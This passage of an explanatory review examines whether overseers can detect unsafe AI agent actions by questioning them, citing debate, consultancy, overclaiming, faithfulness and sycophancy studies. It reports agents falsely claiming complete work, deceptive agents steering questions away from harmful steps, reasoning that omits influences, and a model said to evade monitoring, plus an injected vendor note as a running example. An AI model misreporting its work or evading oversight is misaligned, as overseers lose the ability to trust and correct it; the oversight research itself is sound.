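An overseer who relies on hunches can also miss a risk by suspecting nothing or suspecting the wrong thing. A deceptive agent can make either mistake more likely by volunteering details about harmless parts of the plan. An overseer who only follows up on the agent's last answer may never ask about the harmful part.

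Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the two approaches. In each round, the person asks a random question with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses one based on the conversation. The AI can't tell which kind it is getting, so it can't save its honest answers for the random questions. But a pass counts only for the protection that the random questions provide. In the conference example, if one question in five is random, the organizer needs 1,663 passes instead of 332. That figure deliberately leaves out any benefit from hunches, so it is a poor estimate of how well a knowledgeable person would do in practice.

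### Questioning can make a speaker seem more honest

Asking a person for more detail makes them seem more truthful, but it does not reliably help anyone tell whether they are lying. Levine and McCornack (2001), in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, named this finding the probing effect. In earlier experiments, people who asked probing questions rated the speaker as more honest than people who didn't ask did, whether or not the speaker was lying. The correlation between probing and perceived honesty was 0.22 in one experiment and 0.57 in another. People who only watched the questioning also rated the speaker as more honest.

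Many researchers thought that speakers noticed the suspicion and changed their behaviour to look honest. Levine and McCornack tested this by keeping the speakers' behaviour the same. They filmed students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire, after an assistant had changed some answers so that the students had to defend opinions they did not hold. The interviewer asked each student to say a little more. The researchers then edited the soundtrack so that this follow-up was friendly or neutral in some versions, openly doubtful in another ("I don't think you really circled that"), and absent in the last.

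The 337 viewers still found the questioned speakers more honest, although the speakers behaved identically in every version. The viewers' confidence in their own judgment did not explain the effect either. One of two further experiments gave ambiguous results. The other supported a simpler explanation, that people use the questioning itself as a shortcut and find speakers more believable if they have been questioned.

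If this carries over to AI agents, an overseer could ask a vague question, get a vague answer and be reassured, and so might a manager who later read the exchange. However, these experiments used short statements about personal opinions, and the viewers had no records to check. The results give reason to be wary of the kind of question that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their evidence, but they show little about questions with checkable answers.

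### Some questions separate true answers from false ones

How well an interviewer can detect lies depends heavily on the questions. People who judge honesty from an ordinary interview are right about 54 per cent of the time on average, only slightly better than chance. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six experiments with questions chosen to separate liars from honest people. Three of the experiments produced accuracy above 70 per cent with students and experienced judges. In the last experiment, changing the questions raised accuracy from 32 to 73 per cent.

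An accuracy of 32 per cent is much worse than guessing, and reversing every verdict would have given 68 per cent. Levine told Medical Xpress (2014) that bad questions can also make honest people look guilty. Experience did not prevent errors, since some questions in the 2014 experiments misled federal investigators but not students. In a replication with 81 South Korean students, *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023) again found accuracy of around 30 per cent with poor questions and up to 65 per cent with good ones.

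Probability theory gives a compact account of what makes a question useful:

odds of a violation after the answer = odds before × P(answer if there is a violation) / P(answer if there is none)

A useful question asks for a fact that differs between a safe file and an unsafe one. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an agent answers yes to "Is this safe to send?" 95 per cent of the time when the file breaks a rule and 99 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A yes then barely changes the odds of a violation. Now suppose the overseer asks what each row contains. The agent answers "one invoice" 90 per cent of the time when the file holds raw rows, which break the rule, and 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, when it holds only totals. That answer multiplies the odds of a violation by 90. If one request in 20 contained such a violation, the answer would raise its probability from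 5 to about 83 per cent.

Wording can also affect how much people disclose. In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018), people in face-to-face recruitment meetings revealed more unflattering information when a question presumed a problem than when it presumed there was none or was general. They seem to have inferred that the person asking was assertive and already knew something. By analogy, "What does the file contain besides totals?" might work better than "It's just the totals, isn't it?" An AI agent may not make the same inference, but the first question at least asks for the missing information.

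### Asking before showing the evidence

Police researchers have developed an interviewing method, the strategic use of evidence, that relies on records instead of demeanour. The interviewer lets the suspect give an account before revealing what the police already know. Honest suspects tend to be forthcoming, while liars tend to leave out or deny incriminating details and so contradict evidence they have not yet seen. In a Swedish experiment, police recruits who used the method judged 85 per cent of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for recruits who relied on their ordinary interviewing skills.

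The interviewer can also reveal a single piece of evidence gradually. *Using large language model based AI suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) describes interviewers who start with vague "information" that the suspect was near a certain street, then give the exact address, and only then mention surveillance footage. A liar who changes the story at each step contradicts earlier statements. But many liars stick to their original account, so contradicting the evidence is a more common sign of lying than contradicting an earlier statement.

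In their own experiment, 78 people each interviewed a mock suspect who might have left a bomb at a train station. Some interviewers had been taught the method, some had also practised on AI-generated suspects, and the rest had no training. Trained interviewers drew more contradictions out of the liars than untrained ones did. Those who had also practised judged honesty more accurately than the untrained group, but their advantage over those who had only been taught the method was not robust. The mock suspects were not allowed to stay silent.

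An overseer could follow the same order with an agent by asking which files went into report.csv, waiting for the answer, and then comparing it with the log. Showing the log first would encourage the agent to fit its explanation to the log. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a review of the police research, warns that revealing too much evidence early can help a deceptive person sound convincing.

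The comparison with suspects has limits. If an agent can read its own log, withholding the log achieves nothing. That matters less than it would with a suspect, because an agent that matches its answer to an accurate log has to mention the invoice rows. An agent that mistook the planted note for a real instruction has no reason to hide the rows and may describe them openly. The overseer will then catch the problem only by remembering what the user originally allowed.

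### Cross-examination can change correct answers

Experiments suggest that cross-examination can make witnesses less accurate, although the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". In one experiment, 22 students watched a video of a staged theft and described what they had seen. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to make each of them change their testimony on four points. Nearly three quarters changed at least one answer. The students gave up correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26 per cent.

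Children were even more vulnerable. Researchers took five- and six-year-olds to a police station, interviewed them about the visit and cross-examined them eight months later. About 85 per cent changed their original account, and they were as likely to abandon a correct answer as an incorrect one.

Pressure can reduce accuracy even when it changes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. In an experiment with 151 adults, witnesses under cross-examination changed 53 per cent of their incorrect answers and 32 per cent of their correct ones. But most of their original answers were correct, so they changed 724 correct answers and only 369 incorrect ones, and their overall accuracy fell. An overseer would face the same problem with an agent whose answers are mostly correct.

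Confusing wording caused most of the harm in that experiment. Witnesses did worst on questions such as "Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?" Leading questions did not measurably reduce accuracy, and in a follow-up they produced better answers than simple questions, possibly because they made witnesses wary. Witnesses were also more accurate when they added details in their own words instead of only answering yes or no, especially when the questions were confusing.

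Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, so an agent's retraction is weak evidence that its original answer was wrong. The question "Are you sure you didn't include any invoice rows?" is negatively worded and leading, and a nervous-sounding apology in reply would prove little. An overseer who doubts an answer will usually learn more by opening the file or the log than by asking again more forcefully.

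## Did asking questions help judges in debate experiments?

AI safety researchers have run experiments that come closer to an approval decision than the studies of cross-examination, which tested people's memories of an event. In a setup called consultancy, a judge questions an expert who has information the judge lacks, and then decides whether to accept the expert's answer. Researchers have mostly used consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before the same kind of judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

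### How consultancy resembles an approval request

An overseer who questions an agent is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The agent has read the files and done the work, and the overseer learns about both mainly from the agent. The agent defends one option, and nobody argues against it.

The main difference between a consultant and an agent is how often each is wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case, with the consultant assigned at random to defend the right or the wrong answer. An agent normally proposes the action it rates best, so its proposals should be sound far more than half the time. A consultant assigned the wrong answer resembles an agent that knows its proposal is bad and tries to get it approved anyway.

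This difference affects how to read the results. Let *p* be the share of wrong proposals, *r* the share of right proposals that the judge accepts, and *w* the share of wrong proposals that the judge accepts. Then:

accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × (1 − *w*)

In an approval setting, *w* is the rate of unsafe approvals and 1 − *r* is the rate of wrongful refusals. In consultancy, *p* is one half, so the two kinds of error count equally. When most proposals are safe, accuracy depends almost entirely on *r*, and a judge who approves everything has high accuracy.

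### Human experts and GPT-4 in 2023

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as experts and judges. The experts read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. Experts could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the experts in every round and decided when to stop. In other sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the experts.

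| Measure | Human consultancy | Human debate | GPT-4 consultancy | GPT-4 debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 96 | 154 | 76 | 87 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 74% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| The same, when the consultant defended the right answer | about 88% | – | 74% | – |
| The same, when the consultant defended the wrong answer | 60% | – | 87% | – |
| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
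| Average score | −1.24 | −0.89 | −1.16 | −1.20 |

The 88 per cent is an estimate that assumes human consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often.

Judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy, so the ten-point difference between the human versions comes from the second expert, not the questions. But the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, after the mix of participants had changed, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one.

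Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, even though there was no limit on how long the judge could question them. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52 per cent (about 13 of 25, so the percentage is rough) the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A consultant could quote real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out the one that contradicted it. In a debate, the opponent could quote the missing passage. Careful questioning sometimes drew it out in a consultancy too, but the judge had to suspect that it existed.

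Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though the experts' quotations showed them more of the story (5.8 per cent on average, compared with 3.5 per cent). They did worse because the expert choosing the passages wanted them to reach a particular answer. An agent could describe report.csv just as selectively.

Judges were also overconfident after consultancy. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said "50–50" at the start and stopped would score −1. After questioning a human consultant, judges averaged −1.24, although they chose the right answer 74 per cent of the time. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of this. The rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who gave 95 per cent to the wrong answer would score below −4.

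With GPT-4 the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, and judges could catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to supply good arguments for the other side. When it defended the right answer, they had no such clue and remained doubtful.

That result is from 2023. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 lied poorly partly because its developer had trained it to be helpful and honest. It also kept repeating quotations it had already used. A model that argues better would make fewer mistakes for a questioner to notice.

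### The nearest test of questions themselves

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of questions. The researchers used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and 21 people as judges. Each session lasted three rounds. They varied the number of experts and who questioned them.

| Version | Experts | Who asked the questions | Who gave the verdict |
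|---|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two | Nobody | A person who read the transcript |
| Interactive debate | Two | The judge | The same person |
| Static consultancy | One | GPT-4-Turbo | A person who read the transcript |
| Interactive consultancy | One | The judge | The same person |

Across 953 judgments, people chose the right answer in 88 per cent of debates and 78 per cent of consultancies, with the static and interactive versions combined. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy was higher in debates than in consultancies in both versions.

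Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the experts towards whatever seems most uncertain. One likely reason is that the opposing debater already attacks the weak points, which leaves the judge less to add. The judge also had only two chances to speak.

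In 67 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the matter, but the debater did not bring it up, even in response to the judge's questions. Only 5 per cent of the debates with a wrong verdict involved a judge's concern that this debater had not addressed.

Even the "static" version of consultancy included questions, which GPT-4-Turbo asked before the human judge read the transcript. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the static and interactive versions, which suggests that reading someone else's questions and the answers to them may work about as well as asking. The comparison doesn't show how judges would have done if nobody had questioned the consultant.

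The judges' errors resembled those of 2023. In 74 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14 per cent, the judge agreed with the consultant even though it had offered no plausible evidence. Khan and colleagues explain that asking for contrary evidence often fails because an honest consultant has none to offer and a dishonest one hides it, so the judge hears much the same reply from both. The odds formula for useful questions implies that such a reply should barely change the judge's mind.

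### More rounds and better evidence

Khan and colleagues also ran consultancies of up to six rounds with AI models as judges, which give more direct evidence of what extra questioning does. Accuracy rose as the rounds went on because consultants with the wrong answer lost more of their persuasiveness than consultants with the right answer did. The researchers suspect that asking questions made the AI judges less inclined to agree with the consultant.

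This is the most encouraging result for questioning in these experiments, but it has two weaknesses. Each extra round gave the judge another question, another argument and more quotations, any of which could have caused the improvement. People also may not share the AI judges' initial tendency to agree. In debates, the AI judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters than when nobody did.

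Another test with an AI judge separated the experts' arguments from their evidence. In one version the experts could only argue, in another they could only quote the story, and in a third they could do both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. Human judges seem to have sensed that the quotations were more useful than the arguments, since 81 per cent of those who gave feedback said they relied mostly on the quotations.

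For an approval request, an entry from the action log is the equivalent of a verified quotation. The result suggests that an overseer would do better to ask "Which log entry shows where these rows came from?" than "Why is this file safe to send?", and to weigh the entry more heavily than the agent's commentary on it. The result is also evidence against questioning itself, because the version without any commentary worked best.

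### Why more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

To make the experts more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This made an AI judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

The accuracy formula shows how this can happen. With *p* at one half, accuracy is the average of *r* and 1 − *w*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 85 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 77.5 per cent. If the consultant then becomes more convincing whichever answer it defends, acceptance of wrong answers has more room to rise than acceptance of right ones. If the judge now accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 70 per cent. If the consultant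 always convinced the judge, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, the same as chance.

Khan and colleagues found that selecting the most persuasive argument helped the wrong side more. They think this happened because the models' training had already made them good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, which left the incorrect arguments more room to improve. In debate, though, both sides became more persuasive at once, and the debater with the right answer gained more.

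Some of this held for human judges. When the consultants were weaker models, people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant argued for the right answer, as one would expect if weaker models were less able to mislead them. Agents get better at explaining themselves for many ordinary reasons, so an overseer who relies on those explanations could become worse at catching bad proposals, even if no developer set out to make the agent manipulative.

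### Judges without records to check

Judges in both experiments could rely on quotations from the stories, because the software confirmed every genuine one. Judges had no such quotations in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), which used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its five experiments tested 507 people, of whom 92 took part in the standard debate and 80 in the consultancy.

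Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technical topic, said how confident they were, read three rounds of argument and then chose again. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The debater defending the false statement argued that reliable supersonic flight did not yet exist, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants could have refuted this by looking up Concorde, but they had agreed not to consult other sources.

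| Measure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 67.9 | 73.4 |

People in the debate group improved, although they read a finished transcript and could not ask questions. The consultancy group used a chat platform, under a protocol in which the judge questions the consultant between rounds. These participants apparently asked their own questions, but they did no better than before.

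This does not mean that the questions did harm, because the groups also differed in whether a second expert took part, and the debate group began below chance, which left it more room to improve. The gap between the final scores is also uncertain. On a standard calculation, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate.

The design of consultancy also helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. More than two in five participants changed their answer after talking to the consultant, so the conversations did influence them. But Carro and colleagues had the consultant defend true and false statements in separate runs. People who simply followed it would have moved towards the truth about as often as away from it.

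The rise in confidence is harder to explain away. After consultancy, participants were 16 points more confident but no more accurate. In another of the five experiments, participants' confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 when they discussed a debate with each other, while their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent. A conversation with an agent could falsely reassure an overseer in the same way.

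Even with debate, participants were right only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The tasks and participants differ too much for a direct comparison, but the missing quotations probably explain part of the gap. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct.

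### When the AI system is usually right

Consultancy experiments make the expert wrong half the time, but few agents are wrong that often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people knew that a model was correct most of the time but not always. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so a person who expects the model to be right may read its answers too generously.

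In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as freely as they liked. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

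The participants also had good advice on how to question it. They were told to ask for specific facts before an overall answer, to test each option separately in a fresh conversation, and to ask for detailed reasoning. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

The judges' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time. The published figures are enough to estimate roughly where they gained and lost accuracy.

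| Model's original answer | Participant ended up right | Participant ended up wrong or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Right (576 cases) | about 470 | about 105 |
| Wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

By questioning the model, people avoided 72 of its mistakes but failed to accept about 105 of its correct answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much damage as rejecting a right one, they did better than someone who accepted everything. The difference in damage could easily be that large for an action such as deleting a database, but probably not for renaming a file.

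Skilful questioning exposed the model's error in 40 of these 72 conversations, which is about one in five of all the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in those 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model simply gave the correct answer this time. In the remaining 12, the participant made a slip, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues caution that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that lies competently or holds a consistent but mistaken view.

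Half the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. This group did better when the model's original answer was wrong, and its accuracy did not fall noticeably when the answer was right. Overall, it was 73 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the planned statistical test did not confirm an overall benefit. The result still suggests that the request could include the best case for refusing, as an easy addition for the overseer to read before asking questions.

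Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weaker AI models as judges. In one version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, much as an agent chooses which action to propose. When it chose the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer more often if no opponent argued against it. But when the consultant was right, an opponent made judges less accurate, so debate had no consistent advantage overall. An opponent can therefore prevent unsafe approvals but also cause wrongful refusals.

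### Suggested questions and local knowledge

The second study by Recchia and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that people just need better questions. In it, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, three quarters of which it had answered correctly, and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it.

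When GPT-4 was wrong, subject experts judged that at least one of the suggestions on its lists would probably lead a researcher to the right answer. But often fewer than half of the suggestions would, and the participants had no way to tell which ones would help. After their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. An approval screen that offers questions written by the agent could have the same weakness, because the agent would be choosing what the overseer checks.

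An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had a more hopeful result. People who talked with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People presumably talk longer about questions they find hard, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations hurt accuracy. But it fits a simple explanation for the original success, that people used their own knowledge where they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

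Overseers often have knowledge of that kind. The user in the invoice example knows that the auditor should receive only totals. The user can apply that knowledge without out-arguing the agent, but only after finding out what the file contains.

### What carries over to approving actions

Questioning works poorly against an expert who selects the evidence, which is the finding that applies most directly to approvals. This was the result in both experiments with stories, although one used human experts and the other an AI model. Consultancy experiments don't cover honest mistakes, which questioning may handle best because the agent has no reason to hide anything.

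The judges could not read the story, but an overseer can often open the file or the log. That makes a false answer riskier for a deceptive agent and a vague answer easier to check. Questioning looks less promising when the overseer has access but lacks expertise. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions. They hid no text from Claude 2, but the debates did not improve its answers.

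Accuracy alone doesn't show how many unsafe requests overseers would approve or how many safe ones they would refuse. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, and overseers made the same errors as the judges who questioned human consultants, they would approve 20 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 114 of the safe ones. With the error rates from Recchia and colleagues' first study, they would approve about 31 and refuse about 170. Overseers who approved everything would be right 95 per cent of the time, more often than either group, but they would approve all 50 unsafe requests.

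The volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' ledger could not ask questions, and their error rates would give about 12 unsafe approvals and 135 wrongful refusals. These figures come from different tasks, so we cannot use them to rank the methods. Judges who expect an expert to be wrong half the time are also likely to be more suspicious than overseers who expect a safe request. But the ledger figures show that questioning should be compared with a well-designed fixed request, not only with a bare prompt.

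None of these experiments compares judges who could question a single expert with judges who couldn't. Khan and colleagues removed the judge's questions only from debate, which still had a second expert, and not from consultancy. Recchia and colleagues compared the accuracy of people who questioned a model with the model's own accuracy, not with that of people who judged the same answers without asking questions. When Carro and colleagues changed the number of experts, they also changed whether judges could ask questions.

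To test this directly, researchers would randomly split overseers into three groups and show them all the same proposals, most of them safe. One group would see a fixed approval request, and another would see the same request and could question the agent. A third would read the answers to questions someone else had asked, because any benefit might come from the extra facts rather than the chance to ask. In that case, a designer could add those facts to the request. The researchers would count approvals of unsafe proposals and refusals of safe ones separately.

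## Can an agent's answers about its own action be believed?

Questioning an agent helps only if its answers are accurate or the overseer can tell when they aren't. An answer can fail in four ways. The agent may not know, for example because it never reopened report.csv after writing it. It may invent a sensible reason for its action that isn't the real one. It may tell the overseer what they seem to want to hear. Or it may lie by saying something it believes is false.

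### How accurately agents report their work

Agents often misreport even simple facts about what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on review jobs, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each agent had to explain how it had scoped its review, so its report was close to an answer to an overseer's question. The researchers compared the report with a record of what the agent had read, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file.

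Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Even if the agents claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they covered every file, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file.

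These agents could have answered correctly, because their own working material showed which files they had read. Smyth and colleagues make no judgment about why they didn't.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an overseer can usually believe an agent that volunteers a problem.

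Many false reports present a guess as a result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3 per cent of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. One agent told the user that a program should "start normally", although its test had never run the program's actual services. It would have been useful to ask the agent whether it had started the program. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 user reports, or 10.3 per cent, described an agent giving a false account of its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported changing that file.

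### Does an agent know whether it has succeeded?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after a solution was ready. The estimating agent could read the project's files but not run the tests.

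| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, when told to look for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Newer models succeed more often, so the gap may have changed since then. An overconfident agent's estimates could still be useful if they were lower for failed attempts than for successful ones. But when the researchers compared a successful attempt with a failed one, the estimates made afterwards were higher for the successful one only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as they worked, but their confidence fell by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

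Telling the agent to look for bugs first gave the most realistic estimates of any single method. The share of failed attempts that the agent rated at least 70 per cent likely to succeed fell from 72 to 45 per cent. But for GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for successes and failures almost equally, so it didn't help distinguish them. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failures than for successes, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

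The bugs a reviewer reports may be more useful than its probability estimates. In one task, the ordinary reviewer found a one-line change plausible and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent and explained that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output. The solution failed. An overseer can check a claim like that against the code, so it is better to ask "What is the most likely way this could go wrong?" than "How confident are you?"

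An agent's answers about its general habits are even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to a user or lie under pressure. The correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves. If an overseer asks "Do you ever send data you were told to keep private?", the answer therefore mostly reflects what the model expects of AI agents in general, with a slight bias in its own favour.

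### Reasons invented afterwards

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation mentions what influenced the model's answer. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

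In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

An overseer who sees only the final answer learns less than one who also sees the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

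These figures depend heavily on the method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that a keyword search also counts mentions that played no part in the reasoning, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The tests also measure what a model mentions without being asked, and a model that leaves out a hint might still acknowledge it if asked directly.

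The vendor's note in the invoice example works much like a hint. If the overseer asks why report.csv contains individual invoices, the agent may reply that an auditor needs the detail. This plausible answer leaves out the note that led the agent to copy the rows. If the overseer can read the agent's reasoning, they might find the note mentioned there. But this check may be getting weaker. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better at avoiding monitoring.

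### Answers that follow the overseer's lead

Models also tend to change their answers to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is training on people's ratings, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A model that can't work out the answer may also agree with whoever sounds certain.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models a question neutrally and then pushed an answer three times. If the question had a known answer, they always pushed a wrong one. The models ended up accepting it in 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7 per cent of those about puzzles that required combining many clues. When the question was a personal choice with no right answer, the models endorsed the user's preference 77 per cent of the time.

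Models gave in 3.5 per cent of the time on hard puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5 per cent of the time on those they couldn't. When Yang and colleagues ran two of the models with maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any puzzle or equation problem. Across all the questions, 84 per cent of the lasting concessions came right after the first push.

A leading question such as "The file only has totals, doesn't it?" pushes the agent toward an answer before it has said anything. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from that of the alternative answer the user named, and the named answer had almost all the effect on short factual questions. In an approval dialogue, the agent can therefore repeat the overseer's own guess, which then looks like confirmation.

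By analogy with the results of Yang and colleagues, the risk is probably small if the agent has just read the file, larger if it would have to trace the rows through several steps, and largest if the question calls for judgment, as in "The auditor would want the detail, wouldn't she?" Even "What does the file contain besides totals?" could lead an agent to name something that isn't there, because it presumes a problem, though the same wording might get a person to disclose more. "What does each row contain?" doesn't suggest an answer.

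The overseer can also express doubt without suggesting an alternative. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they had answered multiple-choice questions. When allowed a reply of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), one model corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones. When limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3 per cent of the wrong ones. *Not One Belief* found that such challenges led models to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. It used short factual questions, which extra reasoning may do little to help answer.

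As with the cross-examined witnesses, whether a challenge helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The challenge improves accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is about 76 per cent for the model above. If an agent's answers were right 95 per cent of the time and the other rates stayed the same, challenging 1,000 answers would lead it to correct about 22 wrong ones and abandon about 129 right ones. On an easier test, the same model abandoned only 3.6 per cent of its right answers, and the break-even point rose to about 93 per cent. Routinely asking "Are you sure?" would still do slightly more harm than good for an agent that was right 95 per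 cent of the time.

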